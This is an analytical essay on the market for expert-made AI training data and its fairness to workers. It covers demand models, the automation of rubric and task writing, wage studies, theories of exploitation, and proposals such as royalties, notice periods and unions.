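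Nobody has measured *g* or *d* for a whole economy. Ansari and colleagues instead chose ranges they considered cautious, 0.02 to 0.08 for *g* and 0.08 to 0.25 for *d*, along with standard ranges for the other two. They drew values at random 200,000 times and got an average share of 5.85%, which they summarize as 5 to 7%. The middle 80% of the results ran from 3.1% to 8.5%, so the summary makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Raising the top of the range for *g* to 0.12 would bring the average to about 8%.

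In the United States, which has roughly 160 million workers, 5.85% would be more than nine million people, while Mercor's contractors in the second quarter of 2026 did the work of about 4,800 full-time workers. Much of the difference comes from the model's broad definition of data work. If a hospital pharmacist reviews an AI system's warnings about drug interactions and corrects the rules behind them, the hours she spends on this would count as data work. Millions of people could do such work as part of their ordinary jobs even if labs stopped hiring contract experts.

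A second version of the model divides the work into families of similar tasks. Within each family, each extra hour adds less capability than the one before, but new families keep appearing, so data workers move from older families to newer ones. For example, labs might stop buying contract reviews and start paying people to check AI agents that negotiate with suppliers. The contract lawyer's work would end, as in the one-time account, but the industry would continue.

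### What the model assumes

The model assumes that only human labor builds capability, so AI never writes a rubric or notices that one is out of date. If the stock of capability loses any value, people have to replace it. The positive share of human work follows from that assumption and is not an empirical finding.

The human share depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose that AI systems also add capability each year without human labor, and that 20% of the stock goes out of date, as in the first row of the table. If AI adds as much as 6% of the workforce could, the human share falls from 10.7% to 5.4%. At 12%, it falls to zero, because another hour of human data work is then worth less than an hour of ordinary work.

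If AI only makes experts faster, however, the share of people doing data work stays the same in this model, because the amount that each data worker adds, *e*, does not appear in the final formula. If an AI assistant let a lawyer write twice as many rubrics, capability would become more plentiful but each addition would matter less, and the two effects would cancel exactly. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI helps experts write and maintain rubrics or learns to do this work without them.

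In the basic model, people can also move freely between jobs that pay the same. In practice, a tax accountant whose tasks have run out cannot become a chemist just because labs now need chemists. The version with many families allows people to be better at some tasks than others and predicts high pay where few are qualified, but it doesn't cover what happens to someone whose specialty is no longer scarce.

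Ansari and Esposito hold posts at micro1, a data vendor that benefits if customers and investors believe the demand is permanent. That is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, along with the claim that the ranges are cautious, although anyone can check the algebra. Ansari and colleagues suggest measuring depreciation from how often people have to revise rubrics and how often models start failing on a fixed set of cases. Vendors keep such records, which could help settle the matter, but *No Last Mile* reports no measurements from them.

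### Growth and disappearing work in 2026

Vendors' sales show no sign that demand is ending. Mercor expected its annualized revenue to rise from $2 billion in June 2026 to $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to 茄子. In November, Foody wrote that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable.

In its longer-term forecasts, Mercor expects AI startups and large companies to bring it more revenue than model makers by 2028, and model makers' share to fall from about 91% in the first half of 2026 to below a third by 2030. This may mean that Mercor thinks the labs' demand will eventually level off, but any company would tell investors the same thing if they worried about its dependence on a few customers.

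Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. The second kind of knowledge seems much more likely to need updating indefinitely. Training a model on one bank's approval rules doesn't prepare it for another bank's, and both banks may change their rules next year. But the people who know a bank's rules already work there. The bank could ask them to write the tests and hire Mercor only for the method, which would leave little for an outside banker to do.

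Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* tries to show how much work remains. Mercor used an AI judge to match 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations, from a US Labor Department list, to questions from 29 benchmarks. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, had at least five matching questions. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that the benchmarks barely cover or miss entirely.

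That figure overstates the gap, as Mercor partly acknowledges. Any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low. Mercor also left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, so models may already do some of the uncovered tasks well. Not every gap is worth filling, either. Benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill. For example, they cover lawyers' tasks heavily but almost none of the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, who are about equally exposed to AI. If developers have started with the most valuable occupations, each remaining one will probably be worth less to them.

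Rapid growth also fits both accounts, because labs could be buying many one-time lessons. Better evidence would be whether labs buy more data in fields where their models already do well when laws or tools change. Vendors' published revenue doesn't separate such repeat purchases from orders for new or harder work. Software is the closest available test, since labs still pay thousands of dollars for some software tasks even though models have become very good at coding. But labs are mostly buying harder tasks there rather than updating old ones, so these purchases don't show how much work would remain if models stopped improving.

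Workers are less optimistic than vendors. In a New York Times article that The Star republished in the summer of 2026, contractors said their assignments were running out or getting harder. Harder assignments are to be expected as models improve. A lack of assignments could mean that the model has learned the skill, but the lab may also have changed vendors, or the vendor may have signed up too many people. The company may also have replaced the project with a cheaper one, as Mercor did with its Musen project. Contractors usually can't tell which of these has happened.

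Routine labelling in China is a much clearer case of AI replacing the people who trained it. *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (roughly, "In the age of AI, data labellers need to do more than click a mouse"), from the Chinese news outlet 交汇点新闻 (2026), quotes the head of a data company in Xuzhou as saying that automation can replace about 85% of manual labelling in mature fields such as self-driving cars and factory inspection. An image that once took five minutes to label now takes about one, because a machine draws the boxes and a person corrects them. Another Xuzhou firm shrank from more than 100 employees to just over 20 full-time staff within about a year, and its monthly revenue fell from over a million yuan to little more than 100,000.

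Employers in the same region say they can't find enough labellers with professional knowledge. Monthly pay runs from 2,000 yuan for basic work to 50,000 for the most advanced. Labellers of medical images now need to know anatomy, and one project on engineering drawings paid 100 yuan per item because all of the work required training. So far, automation has removed the generalists' work but left much of the specialists' work in place. Whether specialists keep that work depends on how well AI can do it.

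### Rubrics and tasks written by AI

Vendors are trying to automate some of their experts' work. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Handshake AI for writing rubrics without human help. A model drafts five rubrics for a question, and the program keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for missing criteria, partly by having a model write bad answers that might still score well, and removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one.

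When used to rank answers, the resulting rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics 9% more than those from the best competing automatic method did. When Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on health questions, it did 4.5% better with these rubrics than with the strongest competitor's. Both comparisons are with other automatic methods, so to learn how many physicians this one could replace, a lab would need to train one model on its rubrics and another on physicians' rubrics for the same questions. The method also needs a strong model whose answers are usually better, which is a problem for a lab whose own model is already the strongest.

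Tkachenko and colleagues still call experts' rubrics "the gold standard", and they suggest that experts could edit and validate automatically generated ones. If a doctor takes two hours to write a rubric and 20 minutes to correct one, the same doctor can handle six times as many. A lab might then order six times as many rubrics or hire a sixth as many doctors.

Some researchers doubt that models can get much better at writing rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that models can't close the gap with humans simply by spending more computing power on each rubric, because they concentrate on format and length and overlook requirements the user didn't state. It relies on the *RubricBench* experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In one example, the user requested something infeasible. The human rubric required the answer to say so, but the model's rubric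 checked for things like particular software libraries, so an answer that only looked complete passed.

The Handshake result, published four months after the survey, suggests that this is too pessimistic. Extra computing did help when the program tested each criterion on actual answers as well as having a model criticize its own work, and a second round of revision helped again. The automatic rubrics came closer to the experts' but still did not fully agree with them.

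Other methods use experts' knowledge without commissioning new work from them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that AI judges and automatic rubrics underrated expert writing relative to fluent text by models, so training on their scores would teach a model to write worse. Its remedy was to train a judge to prefer published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles to the output of current models. This works only in fields where experts publish their best work, so it is little help with hospital notes or legal advice.

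*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) built rubrics from people's exchanges with an AI agent. For writing, these rubrics caught about as many failures as rubrics that people wrote alone, and for data visualization they caught 17.9% more. If that held for professional work, a lab might learn a lawyer's criteria from the corrections she makes while using its product as a customer, instead of paying her for them as a contractor.

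Automating the writing of training tasks is harder than it looks. According to *AutoGym* (2026), tasks that a model writes in one pass often have "largely cosmetic" difficulty, meaning the wording is convoluted but a model of similar ability can solve them. They may also have no definite right answer, so somebody has to work one out afterwards. *AutoGym* therefore specifies the solution before generating the task and adjusts the difficulty as the model being trained improves.

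*Envs-FORGE* (2026) starts from tasks that already work and has a model make them harder, easier or more varied. This method and three competing ones each used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 working environments. At $15 per million tokens, the price used in Erdil and colleagues' estimate of training costs, generating the text for each environment would cost less than 50 cents, whereas labs pay $200 to $2,000 for most of the tasks they buy. The generated tasks may not be as good, and somebody had to supply the originals. But a vendor that sells simple variations on existing software tasks will find it hard to compete.

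Most of this progress is in computing, where a program can check the result. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys systems in which one AI agent builds the environment, a second writes the tests and a third writes the problem. In another system, agents break working software to create repair tasks. The survey's medical example turns biomedical datasets into coding tasks, which a program can also check, but a program can't check in the same way whether a conversation with a frightened patient was good.

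### Models that design experiments

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* that a model had overtaken experts at one part of designing experiments, a skill that seems to require the kind of judgment that should keep experts in demand longest. They created eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as improving the data used to train a model. Human and AI researchers proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each researcher had up to 40 hours on a single AI chip.

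Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Roughly speaking, it could do in under 18 hours of computing what the best expert did in 40 hours. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The margin is uncertain because there were only eight problems (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

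Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problems for the models and picked ones that produced quick, measurable feedback. The human experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though many researchers now would. Choosing what to study is a different skill, which *rTaste* (2026) tested by asking models to propose small experiments inspired by recent papers. Most of the proposals were sound, but most either tested the paper itself or extended it in ways that many researchers would have thought of. Few opened a new direction.

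Showing that a model had overtaken the experts still took a lot of human work. The problems in *TasteVal* took about 30 hours each to design and build, and at least two experts attempted each one. Labs may keep needing people to run such tests even when models do most of the research, because a model's makers and customers have reason to want an independent check on its abilities. But *TasteVal* involved only eight problems and 24 experts, which is far less work than the tens of thousands of tasks a lab can buy in a month.

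### Wages and hiring in the experts' own professions

Most contract experts have a main occupation or hope to return to one. If AI lowers pay in that occupation, it could matter much more to them than the end of a project.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares how US wages changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in more and less exposed occupations within the same industry or firm. It covers finance, information, professional services and similar industries, and measures exposure with an existing index of the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. By 2025, median hourly wages in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9% relative to those in one at the 10th percentile. If both would otherwise have paid $50 an hour, the more exposed one would pay about $47.55.

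The differences were larger for new jobs. In data from online résumés and job advertisements, advertised wages fell by 8.7% on the same comparison and starting wages by 10.8%. The starting wages are partly estimates, because the data company fills in missing pay from other sources. The results held after Azar and colleagues adjusted for how easily people could do each job from home and for changes in business conditions. They found no detectable change in employment.

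Azar and colleagues also found that the rate at which people in exposed occupations moved straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, or more than a quarter. Workers' decisions to leave also became less sensitive to pay, which suggests that employers had gained monopsony power. A financial analyst with fewer good offers elsewhere has less reason to refuse a data vendor's low rate, so vendors might be able to pay less even if nothing in their own market had changed.

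Freelancers compete for each piece of work, so changes in what clients value may show up sooner. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, an online marketplace for short contracts, from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts per freelancer in translation, the field most exposed to AI, fell by about 7.0% relative to a field with no exposure.

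Siddiq and Zhang then asked what helped freelancers win work. They predicted each freelancer's number of contracts per quarter from her self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly price. They repeated the prediction with every combination of the four to work out how much each contributed. In the most exposed field, the combined importance of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to an unexposed field, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of the data, the changes were larger, at 10.1% and 1.8%.

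Part of the first change is automatic, because the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, which was falling. The growing importance of price is therefore more informative. Clients also shifted toward cheaper freelancers in exposed fields, and freelancers with strong qualifications lost some of their advantage. Siddiq and Zhang think that AI has made the quality of freelancers' work more alike, so clients have less reason to pay for a better freelancer. The evidence has weaknesses, because the importance of price had begun to change slightly before ChatGPT, most profile details come from a single snapshot in March 2026, and the data omit freelancers who had closed their accounts by then.

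Credentials seem to have lost value on Upwork in the same years that data vendors began paying more for them. The buyers in these two markets want different things. A client who wants a brochure translated cares about the finished brochure, and almost anyone can now produce a decent one with AI's help, but a lab whose model can already translate the brochure will pay only for someone who can see what is wrong with the result.

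Neither paper isolates the effect of training data made by experts. Both measure exposure by what language models could do with an occupation's tasks, not by how much data labs bought from people in that occupation. Both also date the change from ChatGPT's release, when labs still relied mainly on generalists. Better hardware, larger models, and the speed at which employers adopted AI could all have contributed to the results. The effects on Upwork grew as the trade in expert data expanded, but much else about AI was growing too, so the timing doesn't show that expert data was the cause.

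A more direct study would compare occupations that are equally exposed to AI but have supplied different amounts of training data. Lawyers and legal secretaries might be a starting point, if the pattern in benchmarks also holds for training data. Researchers could use vendors' records to find out when labs bought tasks in each field, then check whether wages or hiring changed afterwards. The results would not be conclusive, because labs choose fields where they expect customers to use AI, and wages there might have changed anyway.

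### Who will be the next experts

Azar and colleagues found the largest losses in junior positions. In the same comparison between high and low exposure, starting wages fell by about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, while the change for senior positions was too small to distinguish from chance. Wages in junior positions fell for every age group, including people over 40, so the cause seems to be the kind of work rather than the workers' age.

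It is less certain that junior jobs themselves are disappearing. Azar and colleagues cite earlier research by Brynjolfsson and others that found falling employment only among workers aged 22 to 25, and other research that found larger effects on junior staff. They found no fall in total employment in their own data. But lower starting pay could also reduce the number of future experts by making long, expensive training less attractive.

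Any shortage would take years to appear. The experts who wrote tasks for OpenAI's GDPval had 14 years' experience on average, so a typical one started work around 2011. Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 juniors a year and a quarter of them stay for 14 years. If it takes on only 700 in 2026, it will have 175 people with 14 years' experience in 2040 instead of 250. A lab looking for people that senior would not notice the difference before then.

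Firms have reasons to cut junior posts even if everyone will later want more experienced people. A law firm used to recover part of the cost of training an associate by charging clients for her routine work. If AI does that work for less, training her costs the firm more. Much of the later benefit goes to others, including her next employer and perhaps a lab that pays her to write rubrics. But if people in exposed occupations change jobs less often, as one result from the wage study suggests, a firm is more likely to keep someone it trains.

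A shortage of senior lawyers may hardly affect labs if AI learns to write and maintain its own rubrics by 2040, though it might affect people who need a lawyer in court. If Ansari and colleagues are right, labs and other companies will still need experienced people to say when a model has gone wrong. But their basic economic model assumes that workers can always move into data work, and it leaves out the years it takes to become good at judging that work.

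Data work itself might train some of these people. Mechanize's junior programmers learn on the job, and they see whether their code runs. A junior lawyer who spends her first years writing rubrics would learn what good memos contain, but she wouldn't see a client act on one or a judge reject it. Vendors that sell specialist knowledge usually look for people who already have it, but some companies have begun to train their own. According to 交汇点新闻, the Chinese firm 智慧芽, which sells data to drug developers, struggled to find people who understood both AI and their own industry, and started a trainee program for graduates in autumn 2025.

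## Whether the terms are fair to workers

A contract expert might complain that she is paid once for work that a lab can use for years, that a vendor takes advantage of her need for money, that her work harms her colleagues, or that employees get better terms for the same job. Critics often treat these as a single complaint, but resolving one can make another worse. Royalties, for example, would pay her for later uses of her rubrics but give her more reason to help automate her colleagues' work.

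### One payment for work that keeps earning

Labs can keep using a rubric without using it up, but a lawyer who spends ten hours writing one is paid only for those ten hours. If other people keep making money from her judgment, it seems unfair that she receives no further share.

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) make the best-known case for paying people for data. They argue that technology companies should treat data as the product of people's labor, not as a free resource. They had in mind ordinary internet users who tag photos and write reviews in exchange for free services. They also argue that a few dominant buyers keep the price of data low, and that people would produce better data if they were paid for it.

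Contract experts already have some of what this argument supports, since labs pay them and nobody doubts that they are working. The argument also supports better pay and more bargaining power for them, but it doesn't clearly support a royalty, because most workers receive wages, while continuing returns usually go to the owners of capital.

Experts also do better than most people whose existing work is licensed to AI labs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of 24 major data deals paid the original creators. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for posts whose authors get nothing. Some deals do share the money. Journalists at *Le Monde* get 25% of the licensing revenue, a share they won through their union, and HarperCollins splits $5,000 per book equally with the author.

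Many other workers are also paid once for work of lasting value. A consultant who redesigns a factory's schedule gets one fee, even if the factory saves money for twenty years, and a salaried engineer usually signs her inventions over to her employer. Both keep their money if the idea fails. Suppose a lab pays ten workers $1,000 each to write one task. Nine of the tasks don't improve the model, and the tenth brings in $12,000. The lab has spent $10,000, so it makes $2,000 for bearing the risk. If the workers had each taken their own task's earnings instead of a fee, one would have $12,000 and the others nothing. Someone with rent to pay might reasonably prefer the certain $1,000.

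The comparison with the engineer is imperfect, because her salary continues between inventions and she may own shares in the company. In Germany, the law also entitles her to extra pay when her employer claims an invention. Although a single payment for lasting work is common, television actors also get further payments for reruns because their unions bargained for them.

A one-time payment can be fair if it is large enough. A house buyer pays once for decades of shelter, and competition between buyers makes the price reflect that. Labs that expect to use a lawyer's rubrics for years should likewise bid up her rate, if they really compete for her. The complaint is then about bargaining power and information. A lawyer who doesn't know whether the vendor will sell her rubric to one lab or five can't ask for a rate that reflects this.

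### Consent and exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of her, and says this can happen even when she gains from the deal. In its main example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. She agrees and is better off than she would be without it, but most people still think the seller has wronged her. The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer studied such cases, known as mutually beneficial exploitation.

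It is hard to say what makes the price unfair, because the hiker gets more of the benefit than the seller does, about 99.9% if she values her life at $1 million. Wertheimer instead compared the price with the one a competitive market would set if neither side could profit from the other's desperation or ignorance.

Suppose an hour of rubric writing is worth $90 to a vendor after its other costs, and that lawyers would earn $70 for it in a competitive market. A lawyer who has just lost her job would accept as little as $25, while one with a secure job wouldn't give up her evening for less than $60. If the vendor offers each of them $30, the employed lawyer turns it down and loses nothing. The unemployed lawyer accepts and gains $5 an hour over her minimum, but by Wertheimer's test, which compares her pay with the competitive rate, the vendor is underpaying her by $40 an hour.

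The test's result is harder to accept if thousands of lawyers lose their jobs and the competitive rate itself falls to $30. By that standard, the vendor could pay $30 without exploiting anyone, even if nobody could live on it. John Locke made a similar distinction in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could fairly charge the going price for corn in a town close to famine, but could not charge a captain fifty times the usual price for an anchor because his ship was in distress.

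Some philosophers don't accept the market as the standard of fairness. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask whether the deal meets the weaker party's basic needs, so a $30 rate could be exploitative if the lawyer got only five hours a week. That seems too much to ask of a vendor that never offered her a full living. Hillel Steiner asks whether an earlier injustice put her in a weak position, so it would matter whether her old firm dismissed her unlawfully or ran out of clients.

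One side's ignorance also complicates Wertheimer's test, because people often profit fairly from knowing more than their customers, as universities do. A vendor doesn't have to tell a lawyer its margin. Misleading her about how long a project will last is different, because she may turn down other work to take it. Managers reportedly told contractors on Musen, Mercor's cancelled project for Meta, that it would run until the end of the year. When it ended early, a contractor with a secure job would have lost some extra income, but one who was counting on it for rent could have struggled to pay.

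Zwolinski (2007) argues in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* that workers should be free to accept bad terms. He writes about factories in poor countries, but his reasoning also applies to the unemployed lawyer. By taking the $30, she shows that she prefers it to her other options, so anyone who takes the job away will probably harm her. Her choice also concerns something central to her life, and others should respect it even if they would choose differently.

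Zwolinski then asks why anyone would put more blame on an employer that helps a little than on one that doesn't help at all. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Indonesia earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Critics attacked Nike over its factory wages, but few blamed it for doing nothing for the farm workers. Similarly, most companies offer the unemployed lawyer no work, and nobody calls them exploiters.

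This comparison relies on the nonworseness claim, which holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than ignoring her if she consents, she benefits and nobody else suffers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who study exploitation doubt it. Some think that people who deal with each other owe each other more than they owe strangers, though Zwolinski finds the main arguments for this unconvincing. One can also accept the nonworseness claim and conclude that companies that ignore the lawyer are worse than they seem.

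In the example, though, the vendor could do something besides paying her $30 or not hiring her. It could pay her $60 and still make $30 an hour. Zwolinski's argument is therefore a good reason not to ban the job, but a poor defense of the rate. He doesn't claim otherwise, and says that a worker's consent does not make her employer's conduct admirable or even permissible. *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (Zwolinski, 2009) argues that charging high prices after a disaster can be permissible without being virtuous.

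He also distinguishes low pay from violations of workers' rights, which he does count as exploitation. By his test as well as Wertheimer's, a vendor would be exploiting workers if it refused to pay for hours it had agreed to buy. The employed and unemployed lawyers would have the same right to their money, though the employed one could better afford to fight for it.

### Harm to colleagues

The nonworseness claim applies only if a deal harms nobody else, and training data may well harm the expert's colleagues. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members. One of them earns $10,000 by making training data, and the resulting competition from AI costs every member, including her, $1. She gains $9,999, but the profession as a whole loses $90,000, even after counting her fee.

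If each further contribution does the same damage, the losses add up as follows.

| Members who contribute | Net result for each contributor | Result for every other member | Net result for the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$9,999 | −$1 | −$90,000 |
| 1,000 | +$9,000 | −$1,000 | −$90 million |
| 10,000 | $0 | −$10,000 | −$900 million |
| 20,000 | −$10,000 | −$20,000 | −$1.8 billion |

Once more than 10,000 people contribute, even the contributors are worse off than if nobody had contributed. Each still does better by contributing, because refusing would cost her $10,000 and save her $1. Economists call this a collective-action problem. In practice, later contributions would probably do less damage, since the model would already have learned much of what they contain.

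In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. These are beliefs, and nobody has yet separated the effect of expert-made data on wages from the effect of everything else that has improved AI.

It is hard to blame an individual contributor for her colleagues' losses, because if she refuses the work and the vendor hires someone else with the same skills, they lose the same amount. Professionals also routinely take business from one another. When a lawyer cuts her fees and wins clients from other lawyers, few people think she has wronged them. Competition from AI differs in scale, because a lawyer can serve only so many clients, while a lab can run as many copies of a model as customers will pay for.

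Colleagues' losses are partly other people's gains. Suppose lawyers lose the $100,000 because they have to charge less for the same work. Existing clients then save $100,000. If cheaper help is also worth $30,000 to people who couldn't afford a lawyer before, clients gain $130,000 in total. Lawyers lose $90,000 after counting the contributor's fee, and the lab spends $10,000 on that fee, so society gains $30,000, before subtracting her time and the lab's computing. If the model's mistakes cost clients $50,000, however, society loses $20,000.

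The gains could be much larger in medicine, because a correct diagnosis can save a patient's life as well as money. But a lawyer who loses her job gets no share of what clients save. No single contributor could prevent or repay her loss, so she has a stronger claim against governments than against contributors. Governments could tax some of the gains to pay for unemployment benefits or retraining.

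### Different terms for similar work

Two chemists might write the same kind of rubric, one as an AI lab's employee and the other as a contractor through a vendor. The employee may have a salary, health insurance and shares, while the contractor is paid by the hour and may not know which lab she is working for.

If the employee also decides which chemistry tasks the lab needs and answers for the results, she is doing a bigger job than the contractor, which explains some of the difference in their compensation. Risk can justify her shares if she accepted a lower salary to get them, because they may turn out to be worthless. The contractor is paid in cash and loses nothing if the lab's next model fails.

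But risk can't explain why the less secure worker should earn less. Suppose an employee's pay and benefits come to $100 an hour for 1,800 hours a year. A contractor who is available for the same hours but is paid for only three-quarters of them needs about $133 per paid hour to earn as much. A doctor who fills the gaps with her own patients may not need this premium, but someone who has to sit at her computer waiting for tasks does. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 30% of respondents said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

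Withholding credit from contractors is even harder to justify. Employees can at least put the lab's name on their résumés. A lab has a reason not to reveal which chemistry problems its model gets wrong, but it could let the vendor confirm privately that a contractor wrote, for example, 80 chemistry rubrics and that reviewers accepted most of them, since this would reveal almost nothing.

### Who may sell professional know-how

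Some of the knowledge that experts sell may belong to their former employers. Zeff (2025) reports in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* that labs have begun paying former senior employees of banks, consulting firms and law firms for their industry knowledge, instead of signing expensive data contracts with the firms. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, acknowledged that a bank like Goldman Sachs might not love the idea of models that could automate its business.

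A banker can normally take her general skills to a new job, including her sense of when a company's forecasts look too optimistic, even if her former employer dislikes the competition. She can't take the bank's trade secrets or files. Teaching a model how to value a company is therefore very different from giving it the spreadsheet she built for a client. Cases in between are harder to judge. If she rebuilds the spreadsheet from memory with invented numbers, she might reproduce only a standard method, or the one formula that made the bank's version valuable.

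OpenAI and Handshake have asked contractors for real documents, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs, not summaries, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data*. OpenAI tells contractors to remove confidential and personal information before uploading them. It provides a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*.

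Legal experts quoted in these reports think the arrangement is risky because it depends on contractors to recognize what is confidential. A contractor has a financial reason to submit more files, and OpenAI can't easily check her judgment without seeing the material she was supposed to remove. Deleting names from a document also doesn't change who owns it, and in the United States an employer usually owns the copyright in what its employees write for work.

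People mentioned in the files have interests too. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, argue that personal data are tied to a person's dignity, so companies shouldn't treat them as ordinary goods. Writing down a patient's story doesn't give a doctor the right to sell it, even if one rejects this broader view. Contractors can avoid most of the problem by inventing a patient with a realistic illness. Foody describes lawyers outlining a matter while models fill in the emails, which suggests a similar approach for law. Invented files are somewhat less realistic, though, and OpenAI was asking contractors for realism.

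### Royalties and equity

Royalties would most directly address the complaint that workers are paid only once, but a lab would have to work out how much each task had contributed. Some labs already use ablation tests to measure the value of whole batches of tasks, but testing each task this way would be far too expensive, since a single lab might buy 600,000 a year.

Sharing a fixed pool would be simpler. If the lab set aside $60 million for those 600,000 tasks, the workers who wrote them would get an average of $100 per task. The lab would bear the cost at first, but it could then offer $100 less upfront for each new task, so workers would only be trading pay now for pay later. Equal shares would also reward careless tasks as much as good ones, and varying the shares would bring back the measurement problem.

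Giving contractors shares in the company would avoid the need to trace individual tasks. Mercor's investors valued it at $20 billion, so 1% of the company would be worth $200 million. That is about $6,700 each for 30,000 active contractors, but only $40 each for all five million people in its network. Existing shareholders would own less of the company. Contractors might be unable to sell their shares for years, and if Mercor failed, they would lose both their work and their shares. Experts with other income need the money least but could most easily bear that risk.

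### Minimum terms and notice

Notice would help the people whom sudden cancellations hurt most. If all 5,000 people on Musen at its peak had worked 20 hours a week at $21 an hour, two weeks' pay in place of notice would have cost $840 per person, or $4.2 million altogether. The vendor would owe the money, but if the lab had ended the project, the vendor could reasonably ask it for a cancellation fee. A notice rule would also have to cover long pauses, because vendors could otherwise avoid it by pausing projects indefinitely instead of ending them.

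A minimum rate could reduce exploitation, but it might also eliminate jobs. In the earlier example, the unemployed lawyer's work was worth $90 an hour to the vendor, so a $50 minimum would raise her pay from $30 and still leave the vendor with a profit. Someone whose work was worth only $45 would lose the job. Zwolinski warns that employers facing higher minimums may move elsewhere or hire better-qualified people. Wertheimer thought price limits could help when one side has a monopoly, but not in a highly competitive market, where there is no excess profit to give up. The case for a minimum is therefore stronger where vendors have a lot of monopsony power than where they compete for scarce specialists.

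Governments could also make workers less desperate. If unemployment benefits allowed the lawyer to hold out for $50, the vendor would have to offer at least that much, even without a rule about rates. Taxpayers, including those who never use AI, would pay for the benefits. This would work badly if she lost her benefits as soon as she accepted a few hours of contract work, because she might then be better off refusing it.

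### Portable benefits

Portable benefits are contributions toward insurance, sick pay or retirement that a worker keeps when moving from one vendor to another. If every vendor had to contribute an extra 10% of what it paid, a lawyer earning $75,000 a year from contract work would get $7,500, and a generalist with the median pay in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity would get about $2,260.

If health insurance cost $6,000 a year, the lawyer could buy it and have money left over, though she might already have it through another job. The generalist couldn't afford it. A flat percentage therefore gives the least help to those who need it most, unless better-paid work subsidizes the rest. Vendors might also recover the cost by lowering their rates, especially for people who couldn't easily leave. Such benefits would still make it easier for workers to change vendors, which could weaken a vendor's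 hold over them.

### Credit for finished work

A standard certificate stating the field, the hours worked and the share of work that passed review would cost the vendor very little to produce. It might cost the vendor more later if good workers used their certificates to get better offers from competitors. That gives vendors a reason to resist, in addition to their customers' wish for secrecy.

Certificates could also become worthless if vendors gave everyone excellent marks, or unfair if a bad score stayed on a worker's record without explanation. Workers should be able to dispute their ratings and decide who sees them, since some lawyers, for example, would prefer that their firms never found out about the work.

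### Collective bargaining and Google's raters

A union can address a collective-action problem because its members can refuse bad terms together. Lanier and Weyl propose "data labor unions" that could organize strikes and certify data quality. Certification would give buyers a reason to deal with the unions. Members would pay dues and contribute time, and labs would pay higher prices if the union succeeded.

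Google's contracted raters, who assess answers from its search engine and AI products, work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, some began organizing in private groups in late 2023, and about 60 had joined by early 2024. GlobalLogic had around 1,800 people doing this work a year later, so the group was probably a few percent of the workforce.

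In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the U.S. National Labor Relations Board. It alleged that GlobalLogic had banned raters from discussing their pay and fired one for starting conversations about it, according to Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025). The company also fired Ricardo Levario, a prominent organizer, that month. He says that after he sent a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi, GlobalLogic accused him of breaking its rules on social spaces.

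The Nation (2025) reported that workers published a letter in April demanding more equal pay, and that they had little legal recourse because President Trump had left the labor board unable to function. By September, hundreds of raters had lost their jobs, according to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Fired as Company Clamps Down on Organizing* (2025). Some of them believed GlobalLogic was using layoffs to silence the campaign.

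The timing alone doesn't prove retaliation. HR Grapevine (2025) describes internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was developing AI to do the rating, which would give the company another reason to cut jobs. Automation also weakens a union even if the employer obeys the law, because a strike threat matters less to a company that already plans to do without the workers.

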